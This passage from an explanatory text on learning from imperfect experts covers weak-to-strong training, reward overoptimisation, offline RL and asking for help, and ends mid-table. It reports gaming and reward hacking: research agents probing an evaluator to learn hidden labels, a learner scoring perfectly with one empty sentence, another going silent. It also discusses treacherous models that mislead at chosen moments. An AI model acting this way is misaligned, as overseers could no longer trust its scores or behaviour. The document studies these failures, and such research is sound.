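$$(1-\alpha)\,\mathrm{CE}(w, p) + \alpha\,\mathrm{CE}(\hat p, p)$$

Here $w$ is the teacher's probability of "yes", $p$ is the student's, and $\hat p$ is the student's current answer rounded to 0 or 1. CE, the cross-entropy, is lowest when its two arguments match, and $\alpha$ sets how much the student's own answer counts. Suppose the teacher gives "yes" a probability of 30%, the student's current answer is "yes" (so $\hat p = 1$), and $\alpha$ is 0.5. The loss is then lowest when $p$ is $0.5 \times 0.3 + 0.5 \times 1 = 65\%$, so the student's answer can stay "yes". Without the added term, training would push $p$ towards 30%.

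With the smallest teacher and the largest student, this change raised the median PGR on the language questions from about 25% to nearly 80%. The student also copied fewer of the teacher's mistakes. The change made results slightly worse for small students and didn't help on every set of questions. It strengthens the student's confident answers whether or not they are right, so it helps only if the student is usually right when it disagrees with the teacher.

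### Results from 2025 and 2026

Later researchers have kept the three-step comparison, as *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) notes. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, which the newsletter *Import AI* covered in April 2026, Wen, Qiu and colleagues used this comparison to test whether AI agents could invent better training methods. The teacher model had 0.5 billion parameters and the student had 4 billion. The main task was again to predict which chatbot reply people prefer.

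Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four earlier methods and reached a PGR of 0.23. Nine agents running Claude Opus 4.6 reached 0.97 within five days, at a cost of about $18,000. Several of the agents' methods assess the teacher's labels by their fit with the student's existing knowledge. One reached 0.75 by keeping only the half of the labels that best match patterns in the student's internal representations. Another reached 0.78 by estimating when the teacher is likely to be wrong and combining each label with the student's initial prediction.

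The best method also worked on mathematics and coding questions. A second method worked on mathematics but failed on coding, where the student's initial judgments were much less accurate. When Wen and colleagues applied the method that scored 0.78 to Claude Sonnet 4 with their production training system, the gain was only half a percentage point, which could have been chance. Claude's initial judgments of the replies were too weak to correct many labels. They suspect that they asked for those judgments in too simple a way, but they have not yet shown that the gains carry over to large models.

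The score of 0.97 also warrants some caution, because the agents could submit predictions as often as they liked and see the resulting PGR. Correct answers therefore guided their search, even though the student never trained on them. Some agents exploited this by changing one prediction at a time to learn its correct label, and others tried many random starting points and kept the one that happened to score highest. Testing the methods on other datasets reduces this concern, but someone without any correct answers could not have run the same search.

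### Telling an improvement from an error

Suppose a student and its teacher disagree on a fraction $d$ of yes-or-no questions, and the student is right in a fraction $q$ of those disagreements. The student's accuracy then exceeds the teacher's by

$$d\,(2q - 1)$$

If a student disagrees with its teacher on 10% of questions ($d = 0.1$) and is right on three quarters of those ($q = 0.75$), it is five percentage points more accurate than the teacher. If it is right on only a quarter of them, it is five points less accurate. The student can measure $d$ from the teacher's labels, but measuring $q$ requires the correct answers. Two students with the same $d$ can therefore differ in accuracy, with one above the teacher and the other equally far below.

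A theorem in *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) seems to avoid this problem. It shows that, under certain assumptions, a student outperforms its teacher by at least the amount by which they disagree. With squared errors, the answers a student is able to learn can be pictured as a flat surface that includes the truth, with the teacher's answers at a point above it. The student learns the point on the surface nearest to the teacher's. If the teacher is 5 units from the truth and 3 from the student, the student is 4 from the truth, because the three points form a right-angled triangle. The squared error falls from 25 to 16, a reduction of 9, which is the square of the distance between student and teacher.

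The result assumes that the truth lies on the surface, meaning that the student can represent the right answer. If the teacher is right and the student can't represent that answer, the same disagreement of 3 units is entirely the student's error. The size of the disagreement doesn't show whether the assumption holds.

Consistency is a more practical test. If a student ranks reply A above reply B, it should still do so when the replies appear in the opposite order. Wen and colleagues' agents used this test in a method that reached a PGR of 0.93. A student that fails the test has given at least one wrong answer, but one that passes isn't necessarily right, since a student that always ranked the longer reply higher would also be consistent.

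Confidence and agreement have similar limits, because students with the same training can share a false belief, just as experts can. Even deciding when to stop training is difficult without correct answers. When Burns and colleagues used correct answers to choose the stopping point on language questions, PGR was about 10 percentage points higher than when they used the teacher's labels.

A few trusted answers can show whether a student is better than its teacher if the designer uses them on questions where the two disagree. Suppose they disagree on 100 of 1,000 questions. A random sample of 20 questions would contain only about two disagreements. If an expert instead checks 20 of the disagreements and the student is right on 15, a student no better than its teacher would have about a 2% chance of doing at least that well.

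Some tasks can be checked without relying on anyone's opinion. Several of Wen and colleagues' agents ran the programs in the coding questions to see whether they worked. The researchers counted this as cheating because it bypassed the teacher, but a learner outside an experiment would do well to run the code. When only people can judge the answers, the checker needs to know something the teacher didn't, because a checker who shares the teacher's misconceptions will mark the learner wrong on the questions where it has improved on the teacher.

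## Departing from the expert only where the evidence supports it

A learner that plans for itself picks the action with the highest estimated value. That estimate may be high because the action is good or because the learner has overestimated it, and the planner can't distinguish the two cases. The more actions it considers, the more likely it is to choose one it has overestimated.

Suppose every road across a city takes 20 minutes, but a car has to estimate the times. Its errors have a standard deviation of half a minute on the ten roads an expert driver uses and three minutes on 100 roads she has never used. On average, the lowest estimate will be 0.8 minutes too low among her roads and 7.5 minutes too low among the others. The car will almost always choose a road she has never used, with an estimated time of about 12.5 minutes, and the trip will take 20. With 10,000 such roads, the estimate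 would be about 8.4 minutes. If the driver had been avoiding some of them because they are slow, the trip could take much longer than 20 minutes.

The main danger of distrusting the expert too much is that the learner will act on its own errors. Its estimates are worst in situations the expert never encountered, so a planner is most likely to overrate bad actions there.

### How learned rewards mislead a planner

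Most measurements of this effect come from language models. Engineers usually clone human demonstrations first. They then ask people to compare pairs of answers and train a *reward model* to predict which answer people prefer. Finally, they adjust the clone so that the reward model scores its answers higher. If the reward model overrates some kind of answer, this last step tends to make the clone give that kind of answer more often.

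Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured the damage by letting a reward model with 6 billion parameters stand in for people. This "gold" model labelled the comparisons, other reward models learned from its labels, and the learner tried to score well on those. The researchers could then check any answer against the gold score. They measured how far the learner had moved from the clone by the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

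$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\Vert\, \pi_0) = \sum_a \pi(a) \ln \frac{\pi(a)}{\pi_0(a)}$$

Here $\pi$ is the learner's policy and $\pi_0$ is the clone's. The divergence is measured in nats and is zero when the two policies are identical. If the learner always gives an answer that the clone would give with probability one in a thousand, the divergence is $\ln 1000$, or about 6.9 nats.

As the learner moved away from the clone, the learned score kept rising, but the gold score rose and then fell. In the simplest method, best-of-$n$, the clone writes $n$ answers and the reward model picks one. The gold score then closely followed

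$$R = d\,(g - h\,d), \qquad d = \sqrt{\mathrm{KL}}$$

where $g$ measures the early gain and $h$ how quickly it turns into a loss. With $g = 1$ and $h = 0.25$, for example, the score peaks at 4 nats, which corresponds to picking the best of about 150 answers. Picking the best of 60,000, the largest number in the study, would throw away a third of the gain. Reinforcement learning produced a similar rise and fall. So did methods that train directly on comparisons without a separate reward model, according to *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024).

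More recent reward models can fail completely. *Reward Under Attack* (Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues, 2026) trained a small language model on problems from a mathematics competition, using only scores from reward models that check each step of a solution. With one reward model, the score rose from about 0.1 to above 0.8 while accuracy never exceeded 4%. With another, the score reached a perfect 1.0 within 100 training steps and accuracy fell to zero. The learner had begun to answer every problem with "Alright, let's solve this problem step by step," which scored well because that reward model checks for wrong steps and the sentence contains none.

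The problems are hard for such a small model, so the low accuracy alone proves little. Rewording the first learner's solutions without changing the mathematics was a better test. It lowered the average score from 0.641 to 0.472, compared with 0.246 before training, so about 43% of the gain came from style. Tiwari and colleagues also searched for strings of 100 tokens (short pieces of text) that would raise the scores of flawed solutions. The search raised one reward model's average score from 0.237 to 0.954. It failed against the model that later gave perfect scores to an empty sentence, so resisting one kind of search did not protect that model against another.

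A reward model can be accurate on average and still mislead a planner. Suppose its typical error over the clone's answers is 0.05, measured as a root mean square. The whole error might fall on the rarest 1% of answers, where the typical error would then be 0.5. A learner that gives only those answers is exposed to all of it. Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, prove that no method can fully avoid this problem. For any method there is a case in which it falls short of a good policy by at least

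$$\tfrac{1}{4}\sqrt{C\,\varepsilon^2}$$

where $\varepsilon$ is the typical error and $C$ measures coverage. If the good policy gives only answers from that rarest 1%, in the clone's proportions, $C$ is 100 and the shortfall is at least 0.125. In their tests on school mathematics problems, best-of-$n$ accuracy rose and then fell as $n$ grew. A more cautious method, which penalises answers for being much more likely under the learner than under the original model, levelled off instead.

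How far a learner can usefully move also depends on how much evidence it has about the reward. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, derive an upper limit on the real gain in a simplified model:

$$\text{gain} \le \sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\; \ln(1 + 2pM)\}}$$

$K$ is the divergence from the starting policy in nats, $M$ is the number of comparisons, $\sigma$ is the spread of true rewards among possible answers, and $p$ is the share of those answers that are relevant to a question. If $p$ is 1, the limit stops rising at 7.1 nats with 600 comparisons and at 13.3 nats with 300,000. Collecting 500 times as much data therefore raises the highest possible gain by only 37%.

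Aouad and colleagues tested the formula with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and much smaller learned ones. The best gold score grew roughly with $\sqrt{\log M}$, which explained 95% to 99% of the variation. For the smallest reward model, growth with $\log M$ fitted about equally well, but returns diminish quickly under either pattern. The formula explains why gains stop but not why they turn into losses. A learner whose estimates were correct given its data would lose nothing by going further, but real reward models have errors that a planner can exploit. Retraining the reward model on new human feedback slows the decline, although *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) reports that each round helps less than the last.

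### Copying the expert where records are thin

In *offline reinforcement learning*, the learner must choose a policy using only a fixed set of records, which include the reward after each action. It can't try anything out. *Safe Policy Improvement with Baseline Bootstrapping* (Laroche, Trichelair and Tachet des Combes, 2017) proposes a simple limit on how far the learner may depart from the expert. The learner counts how often each action appears in each situation. If the count is below a threshold, it takes that action as often as the expert does in that situation. It gives all the remaining probability to whichever of the other actions has the highest estimated value.

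Suppose a car has 100 recorded mornings at a junction with four roads, and the threshold is 20:

| Road | Mornings | Average minutes | Expert | Ordinary planner | Baseline bootstrapping | Looser version |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 55 | 20 | 55% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| B | 30 | 18 | 30% | 0% | 85% | 97% |
| C | 12 | 22 | 12% | 0% | 12% | 0% |
| D | 3 | 12 | 3% | 100% | 3% | 3% |

The ordinary planner always takes road D, based on only three recorded mornings. If those trips were unusually fast and road D really averages 25 minutes, the planner's trips will average 25 minutes, compared with 19.8 for the driver and 18.7 for baseline bootstrapping. The looser version of baseline bootstrapping may take a rarely recorded action less often than the expert, but never more often. It stops using road C and averages 18.2 minutes.

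If road D really takes 12 minutes, this caution makes baseline bootstrapping average 18.3 minutes when it could have averaged 12. The car would still try road D on 3% of mornings, so if it added its own trips to the records, it would reach the threshold after about 570 more mornings.

Laroche and colleagues prove that, with probability at least $1-\delta$, the learner falls short of the expert by no more than

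$$\frac{4V_{\max}}{1-\gamma}\sqrt{\frac{2}{N}\ln\frac{2|S||A|\,2^{|S|}}{\delta}} \;-\; \text{estimated gain}$$

Here $N$ is the threshold, $V_{\max}$ the largest possible total reward, $\gamma$ the discount factor, and $|S|$ and $|A|$ the numbers of situations and actions. This guarantee is too weak to help choose a threshold in practice. One of the paper's tests used a grid with 25 cells, four actions, a largest reward of 1 and a discount factor of 0.95. With $N = 10$ and $\delta = 5\%$, the first term is about 181, although no policy there could lose more than 1. Reducing that term to 0.1 would require $N$ to be about 33 million.

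The tests were much more encouraging than the theorem. Laroche and colleagues generated 100,000 sets of records for the grid and compared the resulting policies. The ordinary planner beat the expert on average but sometimes learned disastrous policies, even from large datasets, because some actions appeared only once or twice. The looser version has no safety theorem, but it outperformed the expert even in its worst 1% of runs. Another method, which planned for the worst-case *total* reward, stayed in the middle of the grid, where records were plentiful, and never went to the goal.

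A fixed threshold of 20 records, for example, treats an action with 19 records the same as one with none. *Safe Policy Improvement with Soft Baseline Bootstrapping* (2019) softens this cut-off and reports better average performance and safety.

### Planning for the worst plausible gain

Counting works well when situations repeat exactly, but a car's camera almost never records the same image twice. Cheng, Xie and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarially Trained Actor Critic for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, propose *relative pessimism*, which doesn't need counts. The learner considers many possible estimates of how valuable each action is, all roughly consistent with the recorded rewards and outcomes. It then chooses the policy that gains most over the expert under the least favourable estimate. *Neural Network Approximation for Pessimistic Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2023) writes this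 as

$$\max_\pi \min_{f \in F}\; \mathbb{E}\left[f(s,\pi) - f(s,a)\right]$$

where $F$ is the set of estimates consistent with the data. The average covers the recorded situations $s$ and the expert's actions $a$, and $f(s,\pi)$ is the estimated value of what the learner would do instead. This is the same worst-case gain over the expert that a learner can use when it is unsure of the goal, but here the doubt is about the value of actions under a known reward.

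Suppose the driver's long road takes 20 minutes. The records suggest that a middle road would save 1 to 3 minutes. They contain nothing about the short road, which might save 8 minutes or add 30. The worst-case gain is 0 minutes for following her, 1 for the middle road and −30 for the short road, so the car takes the middle road.

As with uncertain goals, the learner can always copy the expert, so its best worst-case gain is never negative. If the correct values are among the estimates, its real gain is at least as large as this worst-case gain. Doubt that affects both plans equally does not change the worst-case gain. If the long and middle roads cross the same bridge, for example, a possible jam there gives the car no reason to avoid the middle road. A car that instead minimises its longest possible trip might avoid the bridge by taking a route that is usually much slower.

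In practice, one neural network produces a policy and another, the critic, is trained to find value estimates that make that policy compare badly with the expert. The designer chooses how strongly the critic's estimates must agree with the recorded rewards. With no such requirement, the method resembles cloning. Cheng and colleagues prove that the learner does at least as well as the expert at every setting, so a designer can begin near cloning and gradually rely more on the rewards. In one test, the learner beat the expert at settings from 0.01 to 10, while a method that planned for worst-case total reward did so only over a narrow range.

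The proof assumes unlimited data, a learner able to represent the expert's policy, and a set of estimates that includes the correct one. With limited data, the guarantee holds only approximately. The learner also can't improve much on the expert unless the records cover a better policy.

### When recorded rewards beat cloning

A learner with recorded rewards can correct an expert's mistakes, but it can also misread chance results. Suppose one road is 2 minutes faster than another on average, and the time on each road varies from day to day with a standard deviation of 5 minutes. One clone takes each road as often as the driver did, another always takes her most common road, and a third learner takes the road with the faster recorded average:

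| Driver takes the faster road | Mornings recorded | Clone that copies her proportions is wrong | Clone that takes her most common road is wrong | Learner that compares times is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 10 | 30% | 0% | 28% |
| 70% | 100 | 30% | 0% | 3% |
| 95% | 100 | 5% | 0% | 19% |
| 95% | 1,000 | 5% | 0% | 0.3% |
| 20% | 100 | 80% | 100% | 5% |

With 100 mornings of data, comparing times works worse than cloning the driver who is right 95% of the time, because only five of those mornings record how long the other road takes. A good expert rarely takes the alternatives, so a learner has little data for comparing them with her usual choice. Rewards matter most when the expert's usual choice is wrong, as in the last row. Comparing the recorded times usually reveals that mistake, which cloning cannot detect.

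Laroche and colleagues found a similar pattern in randomly generated problems with 50 situations. When the expert was only slightly better than random, ordinary planning from the recorded rewards did best on average and was safer. Baseline bootstrapping was too cautious with small datasets. When the expert was close to optimal, only the two versions of baseline bootstrapping were safe in their worst 1% of runs.

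They also ran tests on a simulated helicopter. Its positions and speeds never repeat exactly, so they estimated the counts from how close each situation was to the recorded ones. Ordinary offline learning with a neural network did significantly worse than the expert. Baseline bootstrapping did better than the expert on average with a threshold of 1 or more, and also in its worst 10% of runs with a threshold of 8 or more.

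### A penalty for moving away from a clone

For language models, engineers usually limit departures with a penalty on the divergence from the clone. The learner chooses its probabilities $\pi(a)$ to maximise

$$\sum_a \pi(a)\,r(a) \;-\; \lambda \sum_a \pi(a)\ln\frac{\pi(a)}{\pi_0(a)}$$

where $r(a)$ is the estimated reward and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) gives the standard solution. The probabilities must add up to one, so add a term $\nu\left(\sum_a \pi(a) - 1\right)$ to the objective. At the maximum, the derivative with respect to each $\pi(a)$ is zero:

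$$r(a) - \lambda\left(\ln\frac{\pi(a)}{\pi_0(a)} + 1\right) + \nu = 0$$

Solving for $\pi(a)$, and treating everything that is the same for all actions as a constant, gives

$$\pi(a) \;\propto\; \pi_0(a)\,e^{r(a)/\lambda}$$

The learner therefore starts from the clone's probabilities and multiplies each by a factor that grows exponentially with the reward. Suppose one action has an estimated reward 10 points higher than all the others. Its new probability depends on how likely the clone was to take it:

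| Clone's probability | $\lambda = 1$ | $\lambda = 2$ | $\lambda = 5$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | Above 99.9% | 94% | 45% |
| 0.1% | 96% | 13% | 0.7% |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

*RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022) points out that the solution has the form of Bayes' rule. The clone's probability acts as the prior and the exponential factor as the evidence. A 10-point advantage counts as evidence of about 22,000 to 1 at $\lambda = 1$, but only 148 to 1 at $\lambda = 2$. A designer who doubts the reward model should therefore choose a higher $\lambda$.

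The penalty helps because reward models tend to be more accurate near the answers they were trained on. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) says the penalty keeps the learner close to that data and prevents extreme over-optimisation. But it doesn't improve the reward model. In Gao and colleagues' tests, the penalty had much the same effect as stopping training early. At a given distance from the clone, the gold score was no higher with the penalty than without it, though they warn that this result may depend on their training settings.

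### Why staying close to a clone may not be enough

The penalty measures the learner's distance from a clone of the expert, but the designer wants the learner to stay close to the expert herself. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) shows that these two distances can be completely different. Suppose a driver never runs a red light, but her clone would run one in a thousand. The clone is an excellent imitation, with a divergence of only 0.001 nats from the driver to the clone. If the learned reward overrates running red lights by 10 points and $\lambda$ is 1, the learner will run 96% of them. Its divergence from the clone is a modest 6.4 nats, but its divergence from the driver is infinite, because it does something she never does.

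Cohen and colleagues argue that better imitation wouldn't remove this problem. They consider an ideal Bayesian imitator, which weighs every computable hypothesis about the expert and gives more initial weight to those with shorter descriptions. Suppose ten records show a driver taking the long road in dry weather. The records fit both "she always takes the long road" and "she takes the long road until the first snowfall, then does whatever earns the most reward." The snowfall hypothesis starts with less weight because its description is longer. Until it snows, both hypotheses make the same predictions, so more mornings without snow don't change their relative weights.

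Every hypothesis about the expert has a counterpart like this. If the added clause takes $\Delta$ bits to describe, each counterpart has at least $2^{-\Delta}$ times the weight of the original. So when snow falls, the imitator gives any sequence of actions at least about $2^{-\Delta}$ times the probability that the reward-maximising plan gives it. A learner that switches to this plan diverges from the imitator by at most about $\Delta$ bits, or $0.69\Delta$ nats, however long it follows the plan.

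The paper's theorem states this for any reward and any event that has not happened before. The description must specify the reward, the event, how well the plan must score and a short program that searches for such a plan. It doesn't have to list the plan's actions, so even an elaborate plan can have a short description. If $\Delta$ were 30 bits, a limit of 21 nats over the learner's whole lifetime would allow the switch, even if the expert would never have behaved that way.

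More demonstrations help only by reducing the number of simple events the learner has not seen. After a million mornings, it may have seen snow, but other events will still be new to it. Cohen and colleagues prove that the complexity of the simplest event yet to occur grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity. They compare this with self-driving cars, which keep encountering unfamiliar road conditions despite enormous datasets.

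Changing the measure of distance doesn't necessarily help. With total variation distance, another common measure, only the actions that score highest under the faulty reward become more likely, even if the clone copies the expert perfectly. The divergence penalty at least keeps an action impossible if the clone gives it zero probability.

Cohen and colleagues then tested whether a real language model would leave similar openings. In a conversation between a teacher and a student, the openly available model Mixtral wrote the student's lines and the learner wrote the teacher's. The learner earned more reward when the student's replies were more positive. The learner started as a copy of Mixtral and had a budget that let it diverge from Mixtral by a total of 10 or 20 nats over each 256-token conversation. The researchers used a budget because they couldn't find a penalty that worked. A weak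 penalty had little effect once the learner found a rewarding strategy, and a strong one stopped it from learning at all.

With 20 nats, the learner learned to say nothing. The student then said nothing either, and the sentiment program gave each empty reply a neutral score of 0.5. The first few silences used much of the 20 nats, but Mixtral then predicted more silence, so continuing used very little. With 10 nats, the learner did this less reliably. When GPT-3.5, another language model, compared pairs of conversations, it preferred the original Mixtral teacher to the 20-nat learner 89% of the time and to the 10-nat learner 85% of the time.

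In longer conversations with the same total divergence budget, the silences were about as frequent at 10 nats and more frequent at 20, although the average divergence per token was lower. Behaviour can therefore change permanently even when the divergence per token is low, so a designer should limit the total divergence.

The experiment supports only part of the theory. The learner redirected the clone into silence, a simple pattern, and stayed there with little further divergence from it, as the theory predicts. But silence is simple in itself, so the result doesn't show that reward-maximising plans in general have short descriptions. Cohen and colleagues ran only three trials with 20 nats and four with 10, and they discarded one of the four because that learner earned much less reward than the others. They didn't measure how often real teachers stay silent. They infer that the learner moved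 more than 10 nats from human behaviour because they think it implausible that even one in 22,000 recorded teachers would behave this way, but Mixtral's training text may contain more transcripts with blank replies than they suppose.

A designer might try to catch such behaviour by checking summaries of whole conversations as well as individual words. Each silence is easy to predict from the one before, but "the teacher ignored the student" would stand out in a summary. Cohen and colleagues instead suggest measuring divergence from an imitator that asks the expert for help when it is unsure, though nobody yet has a practical version.

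A broader objection is that a learner that does only what the expert might do can't achieve much that the expert couldn't. People can recognise a cure for malaria without being able to predict the steps that lead to it, so a reward may still guide a learner well where demonstrations do not. Cohen and colleagues accept that their approach could limit what a superhuman system achieves. They aim for a learner that is somewhat better than people and avoids disasters, not one that performs as well as possible.

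The same difficulty arises with a driver who has never used the short road because she wrongly thinks it is closed. A learner using baseline bootstrapping would never take it, and one using relative pessimism would reject it because it might add 30 minutes. A neural clone of the driver would probably give the road a small chance of being chosen, so a learner with a divergence penalty might take it if the estimated reward were high enough. But for the same reason, that learner might also take a road that really is closed.

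## Asking the expert when uncertain

A car can't tell from a driver's records whether a road she has never used is a better route she overlooked or one with a hidden problem. If she is available, the car can ask her. Each question takes her time, so the car has to decide which ones are worth asking.

Suppose a short road saves eight minutes if it is clear and adds thirty if it is jammed, and the driver knows which. The value of asking her is the reward the car expects if it hears her answer first, minus the reward it expects if it acts now:

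$$\text{value} = \mathbb{E}_y\left[\max_a \mathbb{E}[R(a) \mid y]\right] - \max_a \mathbb{E}[R(a)]$$

Here $y$ is the answer and $R(a)$ is the reward for action $a$. The car should ask if this value exceeds the penalty for asking.

| Probability that the short road is clear | Minutes saved without asking | Minutes saved after a correct answer | Value of asking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
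| 50% | 0 | 4.0 | 4.0 |
| 79% | 0 | 6.3 | 6.3 |
| 90% | 4.2 | 7.2 | 3.0 |
| 99% | 7.6 | 7.9 | 0.3 |

If asking a question is as undesirable as losing one minute, the car should ask whenever this probability is between 12.5% and 96.7%. Asking is most valuable near 79%, where the two roads are equally good on average, rather than at 50%, where uncertainty about the road is greatest.

A question is worth nothing if no answer would change what the learner does, as when the long road is best for every goal the driver might have. But an answer may be useful more than once. If the short road is either always clear or always jammed, a question worth 0.4 minutes on one morning is worth 100 minutes over 250 mornings. Learners therefore have the most reason to ask early.

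### Acting only where plausible models agree

In the snowfall example, a clone gave some weight to the hypothesis that the driver would change her behaviour when it snowed. A learner that kept this hypothesis separate from the ordinary one could notice at the first snowfall that the two disagreed and ask her what to do. *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2021) turns this idea into a method for settings that never restart, where the imitator can't experiment freely because it won't get a new car after a crash.

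The imitator begins with a list of possible models of the expert and a prior weight for each. Whenever the expert acts, it multiplies each model's weight by the probability that model gave the action. It doesn't count its own actions as evidence, so it avoids the self-delusions that affect some sequence models.

At each step, the imitator ranks the models by weight. It keeps a model if its weight is at least a fraction $\alpha$ of the combined weight of that model and every model ranked above it. With weights of 60%, 30%, 8% and 2% and $\alpha = 0.05$, it keeps the first three. The fourth has 2% of the combined weight, so the imitator drops it for now.

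The imitator then gives each action the lowest probability that any of the remaining models assigns to it, and uses whatever probability is left over to ask:

| | Action A | Action B | Ask |
|---|---|---|---|
| First model | 0.6 | 0.4 | |
| Second model | 0.5 | 0.5 | |
| Third model | 0.1 | 0.9 | |
| Imitator | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.5 |

When the imitator asks, the expert chooses the action. If the third model is true, action A happens with probability $0.1 + 0.5 \times 0.1 = 0.15$, compared with 0.1 if the expert had been in control. A clone that averaged the three models by weight would choose A with probability 0.53.

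The imitator asks the expert for help when its models disagree about what the expert would do. If every model predicts that a driver will choose at random between two actions, the imitator also chooses at random, without asking. Because it has no reward function, it can't distinguish important disagreements from trivial ones, so it is as likely to ask which of two equally good lanes to take as how to avoid a cliff.

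### What the theorems guarantee

As long as the true model is among those the imitator keeps, the imitator never gives an action more probability than the expert would. If the imitator asks the expert with probability $\theta$, then an action, whether chosen by the imitator or the expert, is at most $1 + \theta$ times as likely as it would be with the expert always in control. If $\theta$ is 0.5, 0.2 and 0.1 on three successive steps, any sequence of events over those steps is at most $1.5 \times 1.2 \times 1.1 = 1.98$ times as likely. A disaster with a one-in-a-million chance under the expert would have at most about a two-in-a-million chance. The protection weakens as the probabilities of asking add up, so the imitator also needs to ask less over time.

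Cohen and colleagues prove that it does:

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t} \theta_t^3\right] \le |A|\,\alpha^{-3}\left(\frac{24}{w} + 12\right)$$

where $|A|$ is the number of actions and $w$ is the prior weight of the true model. A finite sum of cubes still allows endless questions, provided they become rarer. If $\theta_t$ fell as $1/\sqrt{t}$, for example, the cubes would add up to about 2.6, but the imitator would ask about 2,000 questions in its first million steps.

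The true model also provably stays on the list forever with probability at least $1 - \alpha/w$. If it does, the imitator's behaviour converges to the expert's, and events that are sufficiently unlikely under the expert remain unlikely under the imitator. Dividing $\alpha$ by 10 makes the bound on the chance of losing the true model ten times smaller, but raises the limit on the cubes a thousandfold.

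In the simulated example, a travel agent chooses restaurants for three clients. For each request she specifies four features, such as whether the restaurant should have a Michelin star. The imitator considers 531,441 models of her, and a client leaves when the evidence that somebody is choosing wrongly reaches 100 to 1. In 20 runs of 32,768 steps with $\alpha = 10^{-14}$, the imitator asked about 487 questions per run, and no client left. Clients make requests on about three steps in eight, so the imitator asked for help with roughly 4% of requests. If all the models start with equal weight, the theorem's limit on the sum of cubes is about $2 \times 10^{50}$, which is far too loose to predict how few questions the imitator needed.

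The guarantees also require the true model to be on the original list, which Cohen and colleagues concede is unrealistic in many settings. The designer has to choose $\alpha$ without knowing $w$. The last guarantee assumes that the world responds the same way whoever is acting, which would be false if other drivers treated a driverless car differently.

### Objections to the guarantees

The authors announced their work in a forum post, *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem*. The inner alignment problem is the danger that training produces a model with its own goals. Much of the discussion was about treacherous models, which predict the expert correctly until a moment they select, then predict something harmful.

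One commenter argued that the imitator might have to ask the expert an unmanageable number of questions. Suppose all the wrong models agree on a disastrous action on one unknown day, and on every other day a different wrong model disagrees with the rest. The imitator can't tell which kind of day it is, so it has to ask every time, and most answers eliminate only one model. If treacherous models can be 100 bits shorter than the true one, there could be about $2^{100}$ of them ranked ahead of it.

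One author accepted the example but thought it very unlikely in practice. He argued that most wrong models would fail on the first few observations, and that many treacherous ones would depart from the truth at the same important moments, so one answer from the expert could eliminate a large group. He also expected treacherous models to be longer than honest ones, because they have to compute both the truth and when to depart from it. The commenter replied that a program can be shorter than one of its parts if it computes that part instead of storing it. The theorem doesn't settle the dispute, and the author acknowledged that it might be hard to state his argument formally without assuming its conclusion.

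Another commenter sketched a rule that needs fewer questions in a simplified case, with two actions and an expert who never acts at random. Suppose treacherous models have a total weight of at most $\varepsilon$ and the true model has a weight of at least $\delta$. The learner discards all models with weights below $\delta$. It acts if the models favouring one action outweigh the others by more than $\varepsilon$, or if all the remaining models agree. Otherwise it asks. Early questions come when the two sides are nearly tied, so each answer eliminates about half the remaining weight. Later answers each eliminate at least one model. The total is roughly

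$$\log_2\frac{1}{\varepsilon} + \frac{\varepsilon}{\delta}$$

With $\varepsilon = 0.01$ and $\delta = 0.0001$, this comes to about 107 questions. The first commenter agreed that the rule worked in this case but thought $\varepsilon/\delta$ might be $2^{100}$ or more.

Another objection is that engineers don't train neural networks by keeping a ranked list of models. Training usually produces one network, and several networks trained the same way may make the same mistakes. Supporters suggested training a varied population of networks and asking the expert when they disagree. The author agreed that neural networks are a harder case because they lack the error bounds his proof depends on.

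### Rules for asking in practice

Several practical methods, some of which Cohen and colleagues review, use the same idea without its guarantees. In a 2017 method by Zhang and Cho, a second model predicts the clone's error, and the learner asks the expert when the predicted error exceeds a threshold. EnsembleDAgger, which Menda and colleagues published in 2019, consults the expert much more often but doesn't always follow the advice. The clone keeps control unless its action differs too much from the expert's or several clones disagree too much with each other. This lets the learner reach more varied situations, and Menda and colleagues found that it made the learner more robust.

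Hoque and colleagues (2021) use two thresholds to interrupt the expert less often. Suppose the predicted error on successive steps is 0.6, 0.4, 0.6, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.2. A learner that asks only when the prediction is above 0.5 interrupts the expert three times, for one answer each time. A learner that starts asking above 0.5 and stops below 0.25 interrupts once and gets five answers. The expert gives more answers in total, but may find one longer session easier than three short ones.

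ThriftyDAgger, also from 2021, asks either when the clones disagree or when the learner estimates that it has a poor chance of completing the task. Disagreement and risk can each be misleading:

| Situation | Disagreement between clones | Predicted risk | Value of asking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two equally good lanes on a new road | High | Low | None |
| A skid that no action can stop | Low | High | None |
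| An unfamiliar fork with one flooded branch | High | High | High |
| A mistake all the clones share, which has yet to cause an accident | Low | Low | High |

A learner that asks whenever either signal is high would therefore waste two of these questions and fail to ask one that matters. It could avoid the wasted questions by estimating how much the expert's answer would improve its action. It would still miss the shared mistake, because it would have no reason to expect a different answer.

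### Choosing what the expert demonstrates

To infer the expert's goal, a learner can ask for a demonstration in an environment where different goals would lead to different behaviour. In *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Villin, Freihaut and colleagues, 2026), the learner chooses the environment from a fixed set. This is useful when changing the environment is easier than getting another demonstration. A robotics laboratory, for example, can easily change an object's weight or friction, but it needs a skilled operator for every demonstration.

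The learner first cycles through all the environments until its estimate of the reward is good enough to guide its choices. It then chooses the environment that would add most to what it knows, relative to what it has already learned. Suppose a car's information about a driver's preferences measures 100 for travel time and 4 for speed bumps:

| Test track | New information about time | New information about bumps | Largest relative gain |
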